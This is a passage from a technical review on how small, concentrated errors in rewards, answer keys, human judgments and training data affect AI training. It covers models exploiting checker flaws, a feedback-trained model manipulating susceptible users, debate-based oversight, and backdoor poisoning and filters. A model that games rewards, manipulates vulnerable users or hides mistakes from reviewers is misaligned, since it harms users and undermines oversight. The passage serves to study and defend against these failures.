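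Egashira and colleagues tested 51 three-word triggers on OLMo and found that the results depended on how common the trigger was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the original answers, which were somewhat worse than average, and the model trained with it ended up with 2% accuracy. Answers containing "Let me verify" were also worse, but the phrase appeared in only 5.9% of the original answers. The model never learned to exploit it and reached 89% accuracy.

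The checker's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. When the checker accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side, training stalled. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at first, yet OLMo ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed its answers in one direction. The reliability of the errors also mattered, as the models no longer exploited the trigger when the checker accepted "python" answers only half the time.

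The researchers chose these errors to be simple and easy to track. The results held for a 32-billion-parameter model, but they don't show how often real checkers have errors this easy to exploit.

### Errors in real tests and answer keys

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used set of programming problems. Each problem has about three tests, so some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems with the original tests and another with about 100 extra tests per problem. Zhang chose the main analyses in advance and counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extra ones.

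About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 problems. False positives made up 45.9% of accepted programs on the 77 problems that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, and 2.1% on the rest. But the extra tests also had faults, and only about 48% of the false positives were actually wrong programs.

Zhang attributes this concentration to weak tests rather than difficulty, because a problem's leakiness predicted its false positives and difficulty added almost nothing to the prediction. But Zhang measured leakiness as the share of accepted programs that were false positives, which also rises when right answers are rare, as the calculation for hard questions shows. The analysis therefore can't rule out that difficulty contributed by making some problems leakier.

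Training on the original tests raised the model's reward by 8.4 points compared with the extra tests, but hardly affected its ability. It was 0.2 points less accurate than the copy on new problems, with a 95% confidence upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss. False positives did not become more common during training, even when Zhang trained two other models for twice as long, though the test could have missed a modest rise in one of them. The untrained models already made many of the same mistakes.

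Zhang's models didn't learn to exploit these tests, though Egashira's models easily exploited theirs. One likely reason is that "python" worked on every question in Egashira's tests, so a model could learn a single habit that was always rewarded, whereas a gap in the tests for one programming problem rewards only a particular mistake on that problem. Zhang's models were also small, and their training runs were short.

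An average over new problems could still hide damage on some of them. On the new problems that Zhang flagged as leaky, the first model did 1.6 points worse with the original tests than with the extra ones, while a second model did 1.4 points better. There is therefore no clear evidence either way.

Zhu and Kang found much more harm from wrong answer keys. Earlier work had reported that training on entirely wrong answers to mathematics problems was nearly as good as training on right ones. Zhu and Kang checked those answers and found that at least 16% were right. After they removed the right answers, a model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on a standard test than one trained on clean data, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less harm, starting at a loss of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. On database queries,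 where the errors occurred naturally, five models lost between 5.7 and 12.1 points.

A wrong answer key does more damage than a weak test because it also rejects right answers. A weak test accepts right programs and some wrong ones, so the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ for that question is smaller but still positive. A wrong key rejects every right answer and accepts at least one wrong answer, so the factor for that question is negative. If 10% of the keys are wrong, the average factor across all questions is still well above zero, but training pushes the model the wrong way on the questions with wrong keys.

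Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that the studies that found noise harmless mostly flipped rewards at random, whereas Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as answer keys. Gupta and Joshi count these among the errors that a model can't exploit. Zhu and Kang instead describe the model as exploiting its own flawed habits, because it earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on clean ones. The dispute is partly about what counts as exploiting an error, since the model already tended to give those answers and did not need to discover a trick.

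Some real checkers, especially those that are language models, have errors that a model can trigger on any question, and they can fail as badly as the artificial checker that rewarded "python". Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the checker accepted. In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

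The theory predicts no learning when the factor is zero, but random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. This disagreement remains unsettled. The training method may have strengthened habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each test problem, the model reproduced the rest more than half the time. This matters for the wider evidence because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

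### Rare but extreme reward errors

A learned reward model can give scores well above 1, so a few answers with huge scoring errors could dominate the average. Developers usually try to prevent this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the original model gets a reward above t is 1/t², and that all the very high rewards are errors.

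1. Answers with a reward above 1,000 have an average reward of 2,000, and the original model gives one in a million tries.
2. If the trained model gives such answers 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 20. The KL divergence is only about 0.08.
3. Answers with a reward above one million appear once in a trillion tries. Giving them once in 100,000 tries also adds about 20 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is now only 0.00015.

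A model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero by moving further into the tail of the reward errors. Almost all of its answers stay the same, so their true quality need not improve. The penalty on divergence fails because it averages the change over all answers, and when the errors are huge, a tiny change in probability is enough to raise the average reward.

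The theorem proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues thought training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They also tested two reward models of the time and found no good evidence of heavy tails. They searched for high-scoring text, and a model that used the highest-scoring result 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by only 0.03, at a divergence of 13. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can improve quality without limit. The problem can't arise with a checker that gives only 0 or 1, because no answer can earn an extreme reward.

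### Manipulation of a few susceptible users

Developers can also use ratings from a model's own users as the reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one experiment, simulated users told the model about a harmful urge, such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a few gave good ratings when the model encouraged the urge.

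Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from their background, without needing to be told explicitly that they were gullible. It encouraged their harmful urges while treating nearly everyone else properly. Encouraging everybody would have lowered the average rating, so treating the two groups differently earned the highest reward.

The harmful behaviour acts like a backdoor triggered by the user's character, though nobody planted it. It was also hard to detect, since standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. In related experiments where all users were susceptible, adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

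Other language models played the users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations and found that users gave a higher than average share of positive ratings to those that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. When the distortion seemed to have happened, the share was above average for beliefs but well below average for values and actions. This suggests that training on user feedback would encourage some kinds of manipulation and discourage others, though the study did not train a model on the ratings.

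### When an attacker does control the reward

An adversary who can alter rewards also benefits from a learner that chooses its own examples. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and learn only from the reward of the option they pick. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it.

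Suppose a hospital uses such an algorithm to choose between two treatments, and an attacker wants it to choose the worse one. To do this by raising the worse treatment's reward, the attacker would have to intervene nearly every time. If the attacker instead lowers the better treatment's reward, the algorithm's estimate of that treatment soon falls and it rarely tries the treatment again, so the attacker rarely has to act. The local corruption rate for the better treatment can be close to 100%, while the global rate falls towards zero.

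Jun and colleagues prove that, for two common algorithms, the attacker's total change to the rewards needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. Their proofs don't assume that the attacker knows the true average rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total change for one of these algorithms to the order of the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and shows that this is close to the lowest possible.

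The total change to the rewards stays small because the algorithm explores less and less. If the algorithm kept trying random options at a constant rate, the attacker would have to keep altering rewards, and Jun and colleagues' bound on the total change would grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The attacker also needs access to the reward signal, which most outsiders lack.

Users who can rate a chatbot's answers have a weaker form of access. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small number of malicious ratings was enough to make a model give other users false information. It also argues that such attacks need not get harder as models and datasets grow.

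## Human judges who are wrong on a small fraction of questions

No automatic checker can tell whether a long research report is right, and a person may not be able to either. One proposal for supervising AI on such tasks is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in 2018. Two AI models argue about whether an answer is right, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe a recursive form, which works roughly like this:

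1. One model, the defender, supports its answer with several smaller claims.
2. The other model, the challenger, picks one of those claims to dispute.
3. The defender splits that claim in the same way, and the models continue until they reach a question small enough for a person to answer.
4. The person's answer to that question decides the debate.

Suppose the defender claims that 100 studies show a drug is safe, and judging each study takes 100 small questions. Checking everything would take 10,000 human answers, but a debate takes only one. If the challenger is good at finding weak points, a claim whose defender keeps winning would probably pass the full check.

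The full check is only as reliable as the human answers in it. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. A debater could learn to steer the debate towards questions that people get wrong, much as models learned to exploit systematic errors in automatic checkers.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a way to make debate tolerate some of these mistakes. The post, from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. It assumes nothing about which questions those are. Debates then get an extra rule:

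1. The challenger chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ.
2. If the debate needs a person's answer to a question in that set, the challenger can replace the answer with any other.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only if some argument for its claim survives errors on every set of questions of that size. This requirement protects against real human errors because the challenger can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers.

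For example, suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 0.1%, so the challenger can overwrite 1,000 answers. An argument that depends on 20 particular answers all being right fails, because the challenger can overwrite one of them. If an argument depends only on the majority of 5,000 answers, and all 5,000 support it, the challenger can't overwrite the roughly 2,500 needed to reverse the majority.

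Real debaters have limited computing power, so the challenger could choose only sets it can describe efficiently. Irving suspects the rule would still give a useful guarantee, but is not confident.

### Errors that are rare in life and common in debates

The guarantee depends on μ, and Irving points out two very different candidates for it, the natural distribution of questions that people normally meet and the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to them. Debaters might learn to ask strange questions, most of which fall within the small fraction that people get wrong.

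If human judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and training makes debaters 50 times as likely to raise the questions that judges get wrong, judges will be wrong in half of all debates. This is the earlier bound for a changed population, but here training causes the change.

Developers can learn the induced distribution by watching the trained debaters, but they may have little reason to trust people's answers to the odd questions in it. They have more reason to trust answers to ordinary questions, but may not know the natural distribution. Whichever distribution they use, they are still assuming that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions.

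Even a correct ε would limit only the average error, so Buhl and colleagues restrict their safety argument to settings where a few mistakes can't do much damage. Their example is an AI research agent in an offline data centre that its developers regularly reset. They chose AI research partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased about it than about moral or emotional questions.

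### A saved copy of the challenger

The challenger's set may contain far too many questions to list. Irving's solution is to use a saved copy of the challenger to decide which questions are in the set:

1. After the debaters receive the main question, the developer saves the challenger's state. Irving calls this copy Cliff.
2. Anyone who wants to know whether a question is in the set asks the copy, then restores it to its saved state.
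3. The developer draws questions from μ and checks that the copy puts no more than a fraction ε of them in the set.
4. The debate begins, and the challenger may overwrite the answer to any question that the copy puts in the set.

If ε is 1%, the copy should put at most about 100 of 10,000 sampled questions in the set. Restoring the copy each time stops it from adding questions that turn out to matter as the debate goes on.

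The copy must work out which answers will matter before the debate happens, which is difficult. Building up the set as the debate proceeds would be easier, but different branches of an argument can depend on the same question, so the developer can't simply give each branch its own share of ε. Irving did not know how to solve this.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that a team with more time and expertise can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would give some information about ε if μ is known. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the work they want done, then lower it slightly.

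Neither reply fully solves the problem. Comparing ordinary answers with expert ones can't reveal mistakes that the experts share. Setting ε by what still works shows how much error developers can allow for, which may be less than the error people actually make. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing".

Wei Dai's other objection is that letting the challenger overwrite the answers to a fraction of all questions may give it far too much power. Wei Dai's analogy replaces the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers are relevant to that program, so the challenger can overwrite all the relevant ones. The defender then loses unless it can prove its claim without the oracle.

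The corruption budget can exceed the number of answers relevant to a claim, just as it can exceed the number of records from a rare group in a dataset. In the example with a million questions, the challenger can overwrite 1,000 answers, so a true claim with only 500 relevant questions would always lose. False claims would lose too, so the rule might be safe but rarely confirm anything.

Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply did not address it. The analogy assumes that the challenger chooses its set after seeing the main question, as happens in Irving's version with the saved copy. The objection is weaker for claims that many separate lines of evidence support.

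Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that people's errors need a much more detailed model. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a hard task, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a particular direction. In this report's terms, he wanted to replace Irving's global error rate with a local one.

### Limits on each argument

Later protocols avoid part of Wei Dai's second objection by counting only the questions that matter to one result. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use a single model, which must convince a checker that it has correctly carried out a long computation involving many human answers. They assume the result would stay the same if up to a fraction ε of those answers changed.

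Suppose the computation uses 10,000 human answers and ε is 1%. If the model reports a false result, more than 100 of the answers it reports must differ from what people would say. A checker who picks 500 of the questions at random and asks people to answer them has a 99% chance of finding at least one of these differences. Questions outside the computation no longer count, so they can't increase the number of answers the challenger can change.

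Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right would mean little. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

But people must now be right on nearly all the questions in this computation, and a low error rate on other questions doesn't guarantee that. If most of the 10,000 questions depend on one statistical idea that people misunderstand, far more than 1% of the answers could be wrong. Asking more people doesn't help if they share the misunderstanding.

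*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of check more efficient by restoring the model to a saved state between questions, as in Irving's proposal, so that the model can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In a test where an image classifier replaced the human judge, the checker needed a median of about 76 of the classifier's answers, even though the largest computation used 67 million. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere the checker doesn't reset.

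Debate researchers have also limited how much an argument can depend on any one claim, because of a problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest defender can split a problem into many claims, only one of them false, so that neither debater can feasibly find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) try to avoid this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the challenger win at once by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the defender says that a finding is true because most of 99 published papers support it:

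- **The defender says that 66 papers support it.** If the finding is actually false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false one.
- **The defender says that 50 papers support it.** One false claim is enough to reverse the majority, so the challenger might have to check all 50. The rule can forbid this argument.

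Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the case with 66 papers. If the argument has d levels and no step has a sensitivity above ρ, one debate exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1/64, so about 290 debates are enough for a 99% chance of exposing it. Checking every branch would take 99³, or about 970,000, human answers. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgment is through questions put to people.

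This guarantee holds for each main question separately, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions. But Li and colleagues define the right answer to the last small question as whatever the human judge says, so an honest debater can lose if the judge is wrong about it.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) requires each check to have a limited chance of passing a false claim. This limit must hold after every possible conversation, because the model's answers can influence which question comes next. Like Massart's cap, such a limit protects better than a limit on the average, but evidence from ordinary conversations can't show that it holds.

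### How people judge in experiments

Experiments with human judges give some idea of how large ε might be and how well Irving's suggested check would work. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had people research a model's answers online, with or without guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. More time and information therefore don't always expose people's mistakes, though the participants were not the expert teams Irving had in mind.

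A 2025 version of the paper by Recchia and colleagues describes another experiment, in which 192 people discussed hard questions with GPT-4. The model got 75% of the questions right. Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers, which didn't improve accuracy overall but did help when the model was wrong. The researchers say their results cover only these simple methods and are little evidence of whether more elaborate ones would work.

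Full debates did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People judged claims about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve. Groups of judges with weighted votes improved from 46% to 65%.

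Even after a debate, individual judges were wrong 42% of the time, which is far above any small ε. But the researchers chose unfamiliar subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. The judges also had to decide the whole dispute, whereas Irving's assumption concerns only the small questions at the end.

Debaters can also make people's errors more likely. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or logical fallacies. They did this for both true and false accusations. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

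The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so the figure applies to manipulations selected for their effect. Training could select manipulations similarly, since it rewards whatever wins debates. None of the four kinds of manipulation had a statistically significant effect by itself.

### Mistakes that survive review

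Human error may matter most when AI agents research how to make later AI systems safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that such research would contain undetected systematic errors, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Much of the work involves judgments that people systematically get wrong, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour in use.

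Training agents to satisfy human reviewers concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. Suppose an agent makes 990 ordinary mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 99% of the ordinary mistakes but only 10% of the subtle ones. About 10 ordinary and 9 subtle mistakes remain, so the subtle share of mistakes rises from 1% to nearly half. If training penalises the mistakes that reviewers caught, the subtle share should rise further.

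Mistakes can also be correlated across studies. If ten papers suggest that a new model is safe but all rely on the same false assumption, treating them as independent evidence would make people much too confident. Li and colleagues' limit on sensitivity doesn't solve this, because a conclusion that needs only a majority of the ten papers may look robust even though human judges who share the false assumption would accept all ten.

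Bowkis and colleagues argue mainly from reasoning and examples, and they did not measure how many errors escape review. They note that many of the mistakes current models make in research are still fairly easy to catch. They also think splitting a task into parts is useful if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but how often that is true of alignment research is an open question.

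## Why defences tuned to a global fraction miss local corruption

Automatic filters for training data remove errors that would distort some summary of the whole dataset, but they can leave errors that matter for only a few inputs. Similarly, training an agent to satisfy its reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers overlook.

Three defences are common. Trimming discards extreme values, or the examples a model fits worst. Spectral filtering discards points that lie far out in a direction where the data vary too much. Median-like aggregation is used in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their proposed changes to the model's weights, called updates.

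The table assumes that clean data have roughly normal tails and a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions. The guarantees omit constant factors and the error from limited data.

| Defence | What goes in | What it discards | When it stops | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Numbers and ε | The lowest and highest share ε | After one pass | A mean within ε√log(1/ε) of the truth |
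| Loss trimming | Labelled examples and a share to drop | The examples the model fits worst | When the selection settles, or after a set number of rounds | A fit to the majority's pattern, in simple models |
| Spectral filter | Points and ε | Points far out in the direction of greatest variance | When no direction has a variance above about 1 + ε log(1/ε) | A mean within ε√log(1/ε) of the truth, whatever d is |
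| Median of each weight | One update per participant | Nothing, but extreme values lose their pull | After one pass | Each weight within ε, and the whole update within ε√d |

These guarantees all concern one average or one overall fit. None of them limits the share of false records on a particular input.

### Trimming

Trimming works well on a single measurement. A false value 30 standard deviations from the mean is among the most extreme 1%, so a trimmed mean excludes it.

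Distance from the mean is a much poorer sign of corruption when each record contains many measurements. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an ordinary record with d measurements lies about √d from the mean, or 30 when d is 900. A false record at that distance looks no more extreme than a true one. But if 1% of the records are false and all lie 30 from the mean in the same direction, they move the mean by 0.3, more than ten times the error that a good robust method would leave.

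Practical filters have sometimes failed to protect even average accuracy. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang built attacks that got past common filters, including ones based on training loss and on distance to nearest neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised test error from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The same filters stopped many older attacks, which had not taken defences into account.

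### Spectral filtering

A spectral filter looks at the false points together instead of one at a time. Diakonikolas and Kane describe the basic procedure:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is close enough to 1, stop and report the mean of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, remove points that lie far out in that direction, with a cutoff chosen so that most of them are false. Then return to step 1.

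This works because false points can't move the mean far without adding variance. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ, those points must lie an average of δ/ε from the original mean, which adds at least about δ²/ε to the variance. In the example above, 1% of the records move the mean by 0.3 and raise the variance in that direction from 1 to about 10.

The filter can work on real data, although it needs tuning. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that a naive version removed no outliers in many realistic cases, so they adjusted the cutoffs by experiment. They then tried the filter on genetic data from Europeans, whose two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. A small number of corrupted samples ruined the map, and the filter restored it.

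### What a filter set for 1% lets through

When ε is 1%, ε log(1/ε) is about 0.05, so the filter tolerates excess variance of that order. The table shows what happens when a smaller share of the records lies 30 away in one direction.

| Share of records | Shift in the mean | Added variance | Above the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 9 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.01% | 0.003 | 0.09 | Probably |
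| 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.009 | No |
| 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 0.0009 | No |

Suppose a network of hospitals pools 100 million records with 900 measurements each, and 100 of the records are false (the last row of the table). If all 100 concern a condition with only 250 records, 40% of the records on that condition are false, and the filter removes none of them.

The filter has still met its objective, which is to keep the mean accurate and doesn't account for harm to patients with one condition. The mean is off by only 0.00003. Diakonikolas and Kane say that a filter need not find every outlier, only the "consequential outliers" that could noticeably shift the estimate.

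Setting ε to one in a million would not help here. It would lower the tolerance to about 0.00001, but with this many records and measurements, chance alone makes the largest variance in any direction about 1.006. The false records' 0.0009 would be too small to distinguish from that random variation.

Running the filter on the 250 records alone would help a lot, because the false records add about 216 to the variance there. But the analyst would have to know which condition to check.

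### True records that look like errors

Filters can also remove true records, much as least trimmed squares can ignore a minority that follows a different rule. In one version that Diakonikolas and Kane analyse, the filter may discard up to a 6ε fraction of the clean points and is still guaranteed to estimate the mean well. For the hospital with 100,000 records and an ε of 1%, that is almost 6,000 true records. The hospital has only 2,000 records on the rare disease, so the filter could discard every true one among them without breaking its guarantee.

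Trimming by loss can make a rare group easier to corrupt. Suppose this time that clerks have wrongly listed a common illness in only 500 of the 2,000 records on the rare disease, and that every other record is true. The global corruption rate is 0.5% and the local rate is 25%.

1. A model trained on all the records first learns to predict the common illness for these patients. It therefore fits the 500 false records well and the 1,500 true ones badly.
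2. The analyst drops the 1% of records with the highest loss. If these all come from the rare-disease group, the analyst has dropped 1,000 true records.
3. The group now has 500 true records and 500 false ones, so the local rate has doubled to 50%.

In this constructed example, an attacker would have needed to add 1,001 false records to outnumber the true ones before trimming, but needs only one afterwards. A model that learned the rare disease early would not make the same mistake. The risk is greatest when the group is small and looks much like a larger one.

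### Combining updates from many participants

One dishonest participant can move a simple average of the updates as far as it likes, so a server can take the median of each weight instead. Suppose 1,000 hospitals take part, and the honest values for some weight are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Ten dishonest hospitals can move the median by only about 0.013, which is less than its random error of about 0.04.

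But the median also discards information that only a few participants have. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 hospitals treat the rare disease, and one weight matters only for that disease. If those 10 propose raising it by 1 and the others propose no change, the average change is 0.01 and the median change is zero. These numbers don't show whether the 10 hospitals are attackers or specialists.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes "edge-case backdoors" in federated learning, which make models misclassify inputs that seem easy but are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. With careful tuning, the attacks worked on several tasks, including image classification and text prediction. They probably succeeded partly because honest participants have few examples of such inputs, so their updates do little to correct the error.

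The paper also proves that a model robust to backdoors must be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Nobody had achieved that robustness, so a complete defence against backdoors seemed infeasible. The paper also warns of serious consequences for fairness, since errors on unusual inputs may mostly affect people who are themselves unusual.

### Filters that search for backdoors

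Defenders have since built filters for small groups of poisoned examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) adapted spectral filtering to images by applying it to the network's internal representation of each image, because the backdoor's signal was too weak in the raw pixels. It also ran the filter separately on each class.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" describes a filter that is run on each class separately, which raises the corruption rate it faces when the poison is concentrated in one class. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, as few as 250 poisoned images were enough for a backdoor. That is 0.5% of the training set but 5% of the class they were mislabelled as. The paper proves that the filter can separate poisoned from clean images if the two groups' means are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the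 data being filtered. The required distance is about 35 standard deviations when ε is 0.5%, 11 when it is 5%, and 2,400 when it is one in a million.

In one set of experiments, filtering often removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. Robust training methods designed to protect average accuracy could not reliably find the same images.

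The filter also removes many clean images. It discards 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned examples from every class, because the analyst doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With 250 suspected, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 are clean. This loss is tolerable in CIFAR-10 because each class has 5,000 images, but the same rule would remove every image from a class with 375 or fewer.

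The analyst must also guess how much to remove. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues tested this filter in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), using models that summarise code, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned. In two thirds of the cases, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one case with 5% poisoning, the backdoor still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time with better ones. The best settings depended partly on the poisoning rate.

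They also found that the share of poisoned examples a filter removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor would still work. This makes sense if a backdoor needs a certain number of examples, since a filter could remove most of the poison and still leave enough.

### Removing what a model learns too easily

Models usually learn a backdoor faster than the real task, so poisoned examples have unusually low loss. Newer methods therefore remove the examples with the lowest loss, whereas ordinary trimming removes those with the highest.

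In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) present HARVEY, which trains a model to learn the backdoor and forget the real task, then uses that model to identify poisoned examples. In their main tests, usually with 10% of the data poisoned, HARVEY cut the success rate of all six attacks to below 2% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images. In one of their standard set-ups, about a third of the images it removed were clean.

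Zhao and Wressnegger's later method, ABCS, keeps the examples about which a model stays uncertain for longest during training, and doesn't try to keep all the clean data (*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, 2026). On CIFAR-10 it kept about 55% of the images. With 5% of the data poisoned, eight attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on average, and the most successful one 5.7% of the time. HARVEY did worse in the same comparison, with one attack still succeeding 75% of the time.

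ABCS also did little harm when there was no poison to remove. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy fell from 62% to 61%, whereas an older defence called ABL cut it to 37%. On a traffic-sign dataset with very unequal class sizes, ABCS matched or improved accuracy on the two classes that models found hardest. This is good evidence that a filter need not sacrifice difficult inputs, although Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that ABCS has no theoretical foundation.

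Keeping uncertain examples has a disadvantage when the errors are not backdoors. A clerk's scattered mistakes about a rare disease are hard to learn, so ABCS would tend to keep them along with the correct records of that disease. Ordinary trimming would remove more of both. Neither method can distinguish the mistakes from the correct records when both are hard for the model to learn.

These methods may also work less well when poison is rare. At a 1% poisoning rate, the model learned the backdoor more slowly, which made poisoned examples harder to distinguish from clean ones, although ABCS still kept attack success below 5%. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, but Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with 250 documents, only 0.00016% of its training data.

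Finding 250 poisoned documents among roughly 155 million is much harder than finding 500 poisoned images among 50,000. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean documents would flag about 155,000 of them. Discarding these would hardly affect average performance, but if they clustered in an obscure subject, the filter could remove much of what the dataset contains on that subject.

Some poisoned data may be impossible to filter out even when it is plentiful. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of poisoning that none of the 11 data-level defences tested could reliably stop, even when the defender knew how the attack worked. However, most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so this is not evidence about tiny shares. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the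 attack.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor after training. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods for this on backdoors that bias a model's answers about a topic. Both reduced the bias, but they either made general performance much worse or required a lot of extra computation.

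## Defences that protect each input, group or query

Unlike filters, which have to find false records before they do harm, some defences leave these records in the data and limit how far each one can sway a prediction. Their guarantees can hold for a single input even when an adversary uses its whole budget to attack that input.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a guarantee from a simple vote:

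1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only the content of that example.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on a new input, and the most common answer wins.

Adding or deleting one example changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. That can shrink the lead by two if the vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, an adversary therefore needs about (n₁ − n₂)/2 additions or deletions to threaten the result, and this number is the certificate for the input.

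Suppose 200 models vote 140 to 60 on an easy input. The certificate is 40 insertions, because changing 40 votes only ties the two answers at 100. On a harder input, 70 models choose one answer, 64 choose another and the other 66 are spread across other answers, so the certificate is 3. These certificates assume that the fixed rule for breaking ties picks the original winner. If it picks the runner-up, they drop to 39 and 2. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

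The developer doesn't need clean data to compute any of this. If the data in hand differ from the clean data by no more than the certificate allows, models trained on the clean data would have voted for the same answer.

The table covers results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still had a correct, certified answer.

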